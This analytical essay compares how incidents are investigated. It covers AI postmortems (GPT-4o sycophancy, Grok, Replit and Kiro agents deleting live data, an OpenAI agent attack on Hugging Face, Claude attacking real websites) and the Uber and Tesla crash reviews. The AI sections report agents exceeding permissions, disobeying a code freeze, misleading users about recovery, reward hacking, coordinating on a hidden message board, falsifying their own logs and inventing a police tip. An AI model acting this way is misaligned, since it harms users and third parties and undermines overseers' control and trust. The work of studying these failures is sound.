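*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI's engineers investigated similar complaints about Codex, their own coding agent, but found a combination of gradual shifts and smaller faults rather than a single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and the engineers removed it. More sessions had grown long enough for Codex to replace the conversation with a summary, and accuracy fell each time it did so. A bug in how the software restricted the model's choice of tokens made some answers change language mid-sentence,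 but it affected fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions. The engineers also ruled out several suspected causes, including two extra line breaks that the software had started adding to requests.

This diagnosis of many small causes, each with its own repair, is believable, but investigators who find "no single large cause" may have missed one. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by an outside developer, johnzfitch, describes a defect in a security step that ran when Codex started. The defect first shipped on 1 October 2025, and OpenAI's account at the end of that month did not mention it. The developer reported its root cause on 8 January 2026, with measurements and a way to reproduce it, and lists a fix for the following day. That doesn't establish how many of the earlier complaints the defect caused.

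### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The fault was in the trained model, not in the software that ran it.

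OpenAI shapes a model's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The signals cover qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and engineers decide how much weight each signal gets.

The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the new reward probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

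A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how changes that pass separately can fail together. Suppose training compares a candid reply with a flattering one. The primary signal scores the candid reply 2 points higher, and each of two new signals scores the flattering reply 5 points higher. If engineers give one new signal 20 per cent of the total weight, the candid reply still wins:

0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 5 = +0.6

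If they add both signals, at 20 per cent each, the flattering reply wins:

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.8

Someone testing either signal alone would see the candid reply score higher and might approve the signal. OpenAI's postmortem doesn't give the real weights or scores, and some of the changes may not have been reward signals, so this is only one way the changes could have combined. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and adds that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect. If memory does matter, the same model would flatter some users more than others, depending on what the platform had stored about them.

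OpenAI had several chances to catch the chatbot's sycophancy. The new version did well on standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

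*The New York Times* gives an account that is less favourable to OpenAI. Its reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. In Khaleej Times' syndicated copy, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, four employees say that users preferred this version of ChatGPT and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI's postmortem says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. But The Decoder, summarising the investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone had found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it.

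These accounts are hard to reconcile, and the right fix depends on which is correct. If nobody had identified the problem, a test for sycophancy would have helped. If a team had identified it but managers gave more weight to the figures on returning users, the company needed someone with the authority to stop the release. OpenAI promised both kinds of change. It added sycophancy tests and said that behaviour problems could now block a launch even when user trials looked good.

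On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm quickly. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The case belongs in the bottom left of the opening section's table because a combination of changes caused the failure and a single action, the rollback, reversed it. The rollback undid all the changes at once, so it doesn't show which ones mattered. According to The Decoder, the restored version from March also had problems with sycophancy.

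The incentive behind the update also remained, because people still tended to like agreeable answers and OpenAI still wanted to know what people liked. OpenAI's list of improvements covers testing, approval and communication, but includes no commitment to stop using thumbs-up data as a reward. A company could reasonably keep that signal, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but readers then need to know how much weight it will have and what will balance it. The rollback removed the April combination, but nothing OpenAI announced would end the practice of training on approval. If that practice was the root cause, a future combination could produce the same result.

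OpenAI has since traced a behaviour to a reward more precisely. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had begun mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose for ChatGPT, produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, so a Nerdy response contained on average about 78 times as many as any other response. Engineers compared training answers to the same tasks with and without the creatures, and found that the reward for nerdiness scored the answers with creatures higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they checked.

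The habit then spread to answers outside the Nerdy personality, probably because OpenAI trained later models partly on text that earlier models had written. OpenAI retired the personality, but GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy option and had started training before engineers found the cause, still mentioned goblins more often than the model before it. OpenAI also removed the reward, filtered the training data and, for Codex, added an instruction against goblins. The case was harmless, but it is much better evidence about how a reward changes a model than the sycophancy postmortem, which includes no comparable measurements.

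### Grok's instructions and users' posts

In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed an update made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. According to its statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update had unexpectedly restored old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X.

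Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that the instructions told Grok to tell it like it is and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. They also told it to understand the tone and context of the post it was answering. According to xAI, Grok then picked up extremist views from users' posts and gave "unethical or controversial opinions to engage the user", as quoted in ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts*. xAI removed the old code, rebuilt the surrounding system and published the new instructions.

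This explanation describes an interaction effect, although xAI presented it as a faulty update. The harm required an instruction to match a post's tone, an extremist post, and a model that would write a reply in that tone. The same instruction would do little harm with a post about football, as would an extremist post whose tone the chatbot ignored. If xAI was right about the rest of its explanation, removing the instructions would have been enough to fix the problem.

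xAI was also emphatic that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", a phrase that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes from the statement. The evidence for this is poor. The model was the same before and after the update, so anyone comparing the two periods would notice only the instructions, like Rothman and Greenland's farmer with a single strain of fowl. To test the claim, xAI would have to give the same posts and the same instructions to different models. If the others declined to praise Hitler, then Grok's training was part of the cause.

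Elon Musk, who owns xAI, gave reasons to doubt the company's account. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which sounds like a description of a model. On 12 July, in a post reproduced by Maginative, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the instructions, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He expected the next model to be better. If Musk was right, better instructions would reduce the offensive posts, but some would continue until xAI retrained the model.

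*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) found that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, before the update that it blamed, telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". That instruction may have been harmless until the outdated code was added, or it may have contributed throughout. Either way, xAI had deliberately asked for something close to the attitude that it later attributed to the outdated code. This was a decision rather than a process defect like the accidental update, so the repair is to choose a different instruction.

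xAI also had a commercial reason to call the cause independent of the model. It introduced a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July, the day after it disabled the chatbot, and customers would worry less about a fault in X's software than about one in the model they were buying. xAI was still responsible, though, because it had bought X in March and controlled the model, the instructions and the network that supplied the posts.

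### What companies choose to disclose

Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, compared OpenAI's sycophancy account to a good outage postmortem and called the problem a "personality bug" in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The phrase is apt in that the model had departed from OpenAI's published principles, which discourage sycophancy. But it is also misleading, because people expect a bug to be a slip that someone can find and correct, and here training had produced the sort of answer that its rewards favoured. In the goblin postmortem, OpenAI similarly contrasts the gradual spread of the habit with model bugs that show up in a test and can be traced to a specific change.

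Early announcements tend to make a failure sound smaller than it later proves to be. On 9 September 2025, in *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic told users that a "small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests had been affected and that it had resolved both of the bugs it had found. Eight days later it reported that 16 per cent of requests had been affected in the worst hour, and 30 per cent of Claude Code users. "Small percentage" may still have been accurate as an average over the month. But one of the two bugs was still affecting Opus 3, which Anthropic discovered only on 12 September. This looks like incomplete knowledge rather than concealment, since the company corrected the notice itself. A record of the incident based on the first notice would have had the wrong end date and listed too few models.

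The companies do have a strong argument for investigating these failures themselves, because only they hold the server logs and change history and can undo a change to see what happens. An outsider could have collected strange answers from Claude for months without learning that the compiler was at fault. Anthropic and OpenAI also published unflattering details, such as the missing sycophancy tests and the decision to release despite testers' doubts. These admissions are more credible than the reassurances because they went against the companies' interests, especially in the case of OpenAI, which faces lawsuits over users' conversations with ChatGPT.

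Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, was glad to see so much detail in Anthropic's postmortem, whereas Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, thought it was "the minimum level of transparency" and that users were owed more. I think Kellogg is right that an outsider would need more. Anthropic published code that reproduces the compiler error, so other engineers can check that part, but they can't check whether the three bugs account for the complaints without complaint rates for each service before and after each repair.

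Users sometimes have useful records too. Stella Laurenzo examined 6,852 Claude Code session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away. InfoQ (2026) reports that the symptoms closely matched those in Anthropic's April postmortem, although the postmortem didn't confirm every claim. Laurenzo could tell from the files that Claude's behaviour had changed and roughly when, but couldn't see the bug that deleted its reasoning. Combining users' records with the company's would give a better diagnosis than either alone, and Anthropic says that users' specific, reproducible examples allowed it to find the problems.

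Even honest postmortems are a poor sample of failures. A company usually writes one after a sudden, visible change that it has been able to explain, and all the cases here except the goblins fit that description at least partly. A sudden change is easier to diagnose because engineers can compare the periods before and after it. They can't do this for a condition that was there all along, such as users' liking for agreement or the extremist posts on X. Companies will therefore tend to name the update as the cause and mention the existing condition, if at all, as background.

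## What investigations of agents on live systems found

Engineers investigating a chatbot can often look for the update that changed its behaviour, but an agent can do serious damage without any update, by using access it has had for weeks. Investigators then have to decide how much to blame the agent's action, its permissions, a missing safeguard, or the instruction it received. Replit and Amazon assigned blame differently after two fairly similar incidents, and OpenAI's critics dispute its account of a much larger one.

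### Coding agents with too much access

In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a platform where people make software by describing what they want, deleted a live database of executives' contact details. The database belonged to a web application that Jason Lemkin, a software investor, had spent nine days building with the agent. In December 2025 engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's Kiro agent deal with a problem, and a service went down for about 13 hours.

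| | Replit | Kiro |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | Deleted a live database | Deleted an environment in order to recreate it |
| What it had permission to do | Change live data while still developing the application | Whatever the engineer could do, which was more than Amazon expected |
| Which safeguard was missing | Separate databases for development and live use | Approval by a second person |
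| What the user had told it | To change nothing | To resolve an issue, with nobody stepping in |

Replit's agent disobeyed a plain instruction when it deleted data during a code freeze that Lemkin had declared. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent's later explanation that it had "panicked instead of thinking", but this is weak evidence of why it deleted the data. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't roll back the deletion. Accounts differ on who recovered the data. Lemkin did so by hand, according to Fortune (2025), but Replit did, according to an article about its chief executive's account, reproduced in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The OECD's automated monitor still lists the result as "permanent data loss" in its entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025).

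Fortune quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as writing that an agent in development had deleted live data and that this "should never be possible". Replit began separating development and live databases automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. These changes don't make the agent more obedient, but the separation should prevent a recurrence on Replit by keeping the agent from reaching the live database.

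Replit's repairs to its own platform did not protect other companies' customers, because other platforms still let agents delete live data. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a company founder describes how a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted a live database and its backups at the hosting company Railway in nine seconds. The founder blames "systemic failures" at two vendors.

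The *Financial Times* first reported the Kiro story, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the agent had operator-level permissions and AWS did not require anyone to review its changes. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that one of the newspaper's sources called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

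Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption had affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. It also denied that a second outage, which the newspaper's sources had described, affected AWS. The internal report is not public, so outsiders can't determine whether it did.

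The two sides agree more about the cause of the December outage than the headlines suggest. In the newspaper's own article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It also says that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. Gizmodo replies that although a person could have made the mistake, an AI agent made it.

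Amazon is right that the permissions were a cause, since narrower ones would have prevented the outage. But the agent may also have been a cause. To rule that out, Amazon would need to know how often engineers with equally broad permissions respond to a similar problem by deleting a live environment. If they hardly ever do, the outage was an interaction effect between the permissions and the agent, and "user error" leaves out the agent's part.

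Amazon's fix also went beyond the cause it gave. If the only problem was the settings on one engineer's role, correcting them would have been enough, but Amazon also made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. TechRadar reports that the AI tools had the same permissions as staff but did not need the approval that staff usually do. Giving the tools that access without the usual approval was a management decision, and AWS was at the same time aiming for 80 per cent of its developers to use AI tools every week. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to prefer an explanation that doesn't blame the product. That explanation still leaves Amazon at fault, because the user who made the error worked there.

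### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation. OpenAI had left off safeguards that its customers' models run with, to measure what the models could do. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably falls outside the reporting rules of the EU's AI Act, which exempts testing before a product reaches the market. However, the agents entered live systems, and California has since sued OpenAI.

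The evaluation, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must break into software through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they shared a service that supplied software packages.

The problem began during training in May, when agents that needed a missing file started leaving notes for one another in the package service. Some also used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. An internal team saw signs of both in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' traffic brought the service down. Engineers blocked the flaw that had given agents control of the service, rebuilt it, and restarted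 the evaluations on 7 July.

By the next day, agents had found new ways to reach the internet and exchange messages. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

The repair in early July tested the simplest diagnosis, that a defect in the package service caused the failures. The defect was real, but the same kind of failure returned almost at once after engineers corrected it. Wu also saw a failure recur, on a much smaller scale, after correcting a single script.

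### OpenAI's explanation

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) identifies four patterns in the behaviour of OpenAI's models: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and adopting goals from other agents.

Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend. In one training task that OpenAI describes, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its interface had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received the reward. Such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the experimental model.

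The evidence on persistence is the most striking. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the evaluation but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

This doesn't prove that unsolved tasks caused the behaviour. Agents also work longer on hard tasks, which gives them more time to find the message board, and OpenAI found that participation could rise with both difficulty and effort. Unsolved tasks are also not quite the same as impossible ones. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be broken into in the intended way. If the same share holds for tasks, roughly 270 to 360 would be impossible to solve as intended, well over the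 198 that went unsolved. Some of the earlier "solutions" were presumably unnoticed cheats, because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag and not how an agent had obtained it.

OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of legitimate training, in which models learn to share work through a tool made for that purpose. Over the training run it examined, the overall rate of improvised communication stayed fairly level, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. In a case of borrowed goals, one agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on.

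OpenAI also blames the missing safeguards, and its tests after the incident come close to a controlled comparison. In these tests, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. OpenAI calls the tests preliminary. They may also have used a different model, because OpenAI had locked away the experimental one by late July.

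Its claim about monitoring needs more caution. OpenAI reports that its current monitors, which read agents' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But those are the monitors as they stood in August, after OpenAI had studied the incident for weeks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that the company both missed signs at the time and failed to act on them. An extra alert would have helped only if someone had stopped the run. Küsters also notes that detecting misbehaviour in one agent's record is different from raising a usable alarm across millions of records.

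OpenAI describes the incident as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. This resembles the claim that, in Perrow's view, companies like to make, that their accident was "unique". None of the three conditions was rare. More than a fifth of the tasks had never been solved by any model, OpenAI had given some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its customers get, and agents had been exchanging messages since May. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents used the main message board, but with so many running at once, a few were likely to start a message board.

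### What the independent investigators found

OpenAI invited METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a different account of what the agents were trying to achieve.

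OpenAI calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the attack, but METR found that the agents mostly did not need solutions. Within four hours, they had a universal cheat that produced the flag for any task (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). But they had read the public paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent the following days trying to fool this check, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version had no such check, so any of these agents could have submitted its flag and received full marks.

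OpenAI's account includes this misunderstanding too, but the difference in emphasis affects which fix would work. Keeping the answers off the internet would remove much of the motive if the agents were looking for answers, but it would have achieved little if METR is right that they already had the answers and wanted to know how someone would judge them.

METR also puts much more weight on the group. About 700 agents took part in the attack. One agent with a large remaining budget assigned hundreds of tasks, and in a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point worked on a task that came from it, directly or through others. Some agents ran experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the rest. That is hard to explain if each agent was seeking only its own reward.

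The attack spread in the same way. Among agents already active on the message board, participation rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent after one agent confirmed a way into Hugging Face's servers. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. A few refused, and one wrote that the break-in was "clearly unethical".

This was an interaction effect, though the rate for a single agent was not zero. In May, an agent in training had already used someone's exposed Hugging Face credentials to look for a file it needed. A message board can multiply such a tendency only if agents already have it.

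OpenAI asked METR to analyse only events between 7 and 13 July, Fortune (2026) reports. The formal review period began on 26 June, but almost everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. Training, safeguards and OpenAI's planned repairs were out of scope, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. According to The Decoder, METR had earlier argued that a root cause analysis should determine which training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned countermeasures would work. OpenAI is the public's only source on both questions.

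The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although agents running on that model had joined the attack. The investigators found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

In at least 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of their own actions, apparently in small tests. OpenAI reports that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts METR received. Ezell and colleagues list the records an investigator needs, but they assume that the agent under investigation has not edited them.

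New evidence changed at least one outside diagnosis within weeks. In *OpenAI Model Attacks Hugging Face*, Küsters at first described a single model that escaped to steal answers, and attributed the risk to its freedom of action. After OpenAI gave more details in August, he described a collective of agents sharing what they found, and said reward hacking was only part of the explanation.

### What would prevent another attack

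In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, says that OpenAI's staff "think the problem is mostly prosaic. It's not." He points out that an OpenAI team more than once saw agents using a message board but did not stop the work or tell senior people. He also notes that at least one model in a later attack, on OpenAI's own systems, belonged to the Astra class, which the company was preparing to release.

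Besides patches and firewalls, OpenAI's plan includes training that rewards agents for reporting a broken task and teaches them to distrust unverified instructions and stay within their permissions on long tasks. The disagreement seems to be over whether the agents' failures are separate faults, each of which suitable training can correct, or signs of a more general problem with how the models pursue a score. On the second view, a model that has learned not to use message boards will find another workaround the next time it gets stuck.

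| Suspected cause | Change that should prevent a recurrence | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in shared software | Correct them | Failed in July, when agents found other flaws within days |
| Safeguards missing from evaluations | Use the ones that customers get | Large fall in preliminary tests |
| Tasks with no solution | Remove them, or reward agents for stopping | Strong association, but no test with the tasks removed |
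| Training that rewarded cheating | Also grade how an agent succeeded | Cheating rose during training; no published test of a retrained model in August |
| Agents following one another | Isolate them and teach them to distrust messages | Most agents on the board joined the attack |
| Staff who let the runs continue | Pause a run unless someone shows within 30 minutes that the alert is false | Staff had warnings in May and June |

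The safeguards have the best evidence behind them, but a hundredfold reduction may mean less than it appears to. If it applied evenly, 700 attackers would become 7, which might still have been enough, because a single agent found the credentials that let the others in. But 7 agents might never have met, or might have been too few to divide up the work. When agents influence one another, harm need not fall in proportion to the number willing to cause it, so OpenAI would have to test whole groups to learn how much the safeguards reduce it.

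Comparing models would help separate the effects of training from those of circumstances. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same kind of tasks and the same package service, but it made up only about one in 20 of the agents in the attack. Sol may have been better behaved, or OpenAI may have run fewer copies of it. To tell which, readers would need to know how many agents started on each model, and OpenAI redacted some of the quantitative details of these experiments.

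A better test of Mowshowitz's objection would be to put a retrained model back into a sealed copy of the evaluation, with the same impossible tasks but without the production safeguards. If the model reported that it was stuck and stopped, the faults were probably as specific as OpenAI hopes. EHO Musings, another newsletter, similarly proposes that an agent should count as successful when it establishes that a task can't be done within the rules. In August OpenAI was still developing some of the training meant to produce this behaviour.

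### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's explanation of its incidents also changed as it investigated further. In July 2026 it disclosed that Claude models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a wrong setting had connected it to the internet. All four incidents occurred in evaluations built by the same outside partner, and on those facts the cause was a configuration fault.

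In September Anthropic added two faults in the model to its account of the causes. Claude had tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet, and it had been willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Either a correct setting or a more careful model would probably have prevented much of the harm, so the incorrect setting and the model's faults were joint causes of the kind that Rothman and Greenland describe. Anthropic has since given METR wider access than OpenAI did, for an initial eight weeks and including transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

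Correcting the setting does not help when an agent is supposed to be online. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers cases from testing and internal use, some of them on US government websites. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. In most of the cases, it worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents.

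One case differed because no rule prohibited what the agent did. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder and included a police tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude submitted a message claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms in general. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the department called "unacceptable".

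Adding forms to the list of prohibitions would probably have prevented the false tip, but it would do less to prevent the other cases, in which Claude met a restriction and got around it. A longer list also covers only what someone has anticipated. A more careful model would not have invented a witness statement in a murder case, whether or not the list mentioned forms.

An earlier safeguard might not have caught it either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks an agent when it tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. In this case, Claude had not escaped, and Anthropic had intended it to visit live pages. The company has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This contains the problem during testing, but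 agents meant to work online will still come across forms and paywalls.

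## What official investigations of vehicles and medical devices found

Unlike METR at OpenAI, official investigators of road vehicles don't depend on a company's goodwill. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates individual accidents and recommends changes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator, looks for defects across fleets and can compel manufacturers to provide data. With better evidence, the two agencies found more causes than are listed in most company postmortems. NHTSA also later checked whether repairs had worked.

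### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with an experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's records.

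| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The system switches between "vehicle" and "other" several times |
| 2.6 | It reclassifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that she will travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | It returns to "other", sees her partly in its lane and plans to steer around her |
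| 1.2 | It predicts a collision that it can no longer steer around, and holds off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

The software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it kept treating the woman as something new that had not yet moved. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that "other" objects would stay where they were, so for about four seconds it predicted that she would stay out of the car's path. It could have predicted from her movement that she would cross if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators had occasionally encountered people crossing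 there or on similar roads, and their training covered jaywalkers.

Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision, not just to make the impact less severe.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the car had no way to choose between conflicting braking commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its own system switched on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, compared with 39 mph in the real crash. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British research centre got broadly similar results on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

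The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and did not look up until one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding, which would probably have been enough to avoid the woman or at least hit her more slowly. Five months earlier, Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car. Cameras recorded the remaining operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

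### One probable cause, many contributing factors

The NTSB found that the "probable cause" was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed three failings at Uber as contributing factors: poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators, and too little protection against automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a system that seldom fails. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

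In this verdict, the NTSB names neither the software's failure to recognise a pedestrian nor the disabled Volvo brakes. It discusses both at length in its findings, but it expected an experimental system to make mistakes and criticised Uber for not guarding against them. There was also no obvious malfunction, because the system reported no sensor failures and followed its braking rules. In that respect the crash resembles the English reactor accident that Leveson describes.

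An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash, but so would Volvo's automatic braking, so the counterfactual test doesn't single out the operator. There is still a case for naming her, because watching the road was her main task, Uber's rules prohibited using a phone while driving, and Uber had made her the last defence in an emergency.

But removing a root cause should prevent a recurrence, and replacing this operator would not have done that. The NTSB concluded that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and that they get worse at it as the automation improves. Another operator, alone in the car and unsupervised, might well have stopped paying attention too. Uber's testing arrangements fit the definition of a root cause better than this operator's conduct that evening does.

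The NTSB's six recommendations support the same conclusion. The agency addressed them to NHTSA, the state of Arizona, an association of state motor-vehicle officials, and Uber. None was a request for operators to be more attentive. An incident database entry that listed only the probable cause would record a human error and omit nearly everything the investigators wanted changed.

When the NTSB determines a probable cause, it does not assign fault, and American law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, agreed with the findings but broadened the criticism in a separate statement. He called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and accused Uber, too, of automation complacency for removing the second operator when the tests seemed to be going well.

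Uber changed its software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it, allow for jaywalkers, and brake in an emergency even if braking could only soften the impact. It also put a second person back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention as they drove. Uber's radars and Volvo's braking system both worked but conflicted with each other, so Uber moved its radars to another frequency, which let Volvo's braking stay on as a safeguard.

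### Tesla's Autopilot and its drivers

Tesla's Autopilot controls a car's speed and keeps it in its lane, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. NHTSA began investigating after Teslas using Autopilot crashed into vehicles at emergency scenes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. The agency set aside 377 because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or relevant, or the evidence was unclear. Most of the remaining crashes were of three types.

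| Type of crash | January 2018 to August 2022 | Fatal | August 2022 to August 2023 | Fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The front of the car hits something in its path | 143 | 9 | 68 | 4 |
| The car loses grip on a slippery road | 53 | 0 | 92 | 0 |
| The driver accidentally turns off the steering but not the speed control | 55 | 0 | 56 | 0 |

In the later period, loss of grip was the most common type, but every fatal crash among the three types was a frontal collision. An engineer who ranked problems by frequency would have started with slippery roads and left the deadliest problem for later. The figures for the two periods aren't fully comparable, because for many of the later crashes NHTSA had only Tesla's descriptions, not video or detailed logs.

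The frontal collisions look at first like simple driver error. In 109 of them, NHTSA could measure how long the hazard was visible, and in 59 of those an attentive driver could have seen it for at least five seconds. Among drivers whose response investigators could determine, 82 per cent did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

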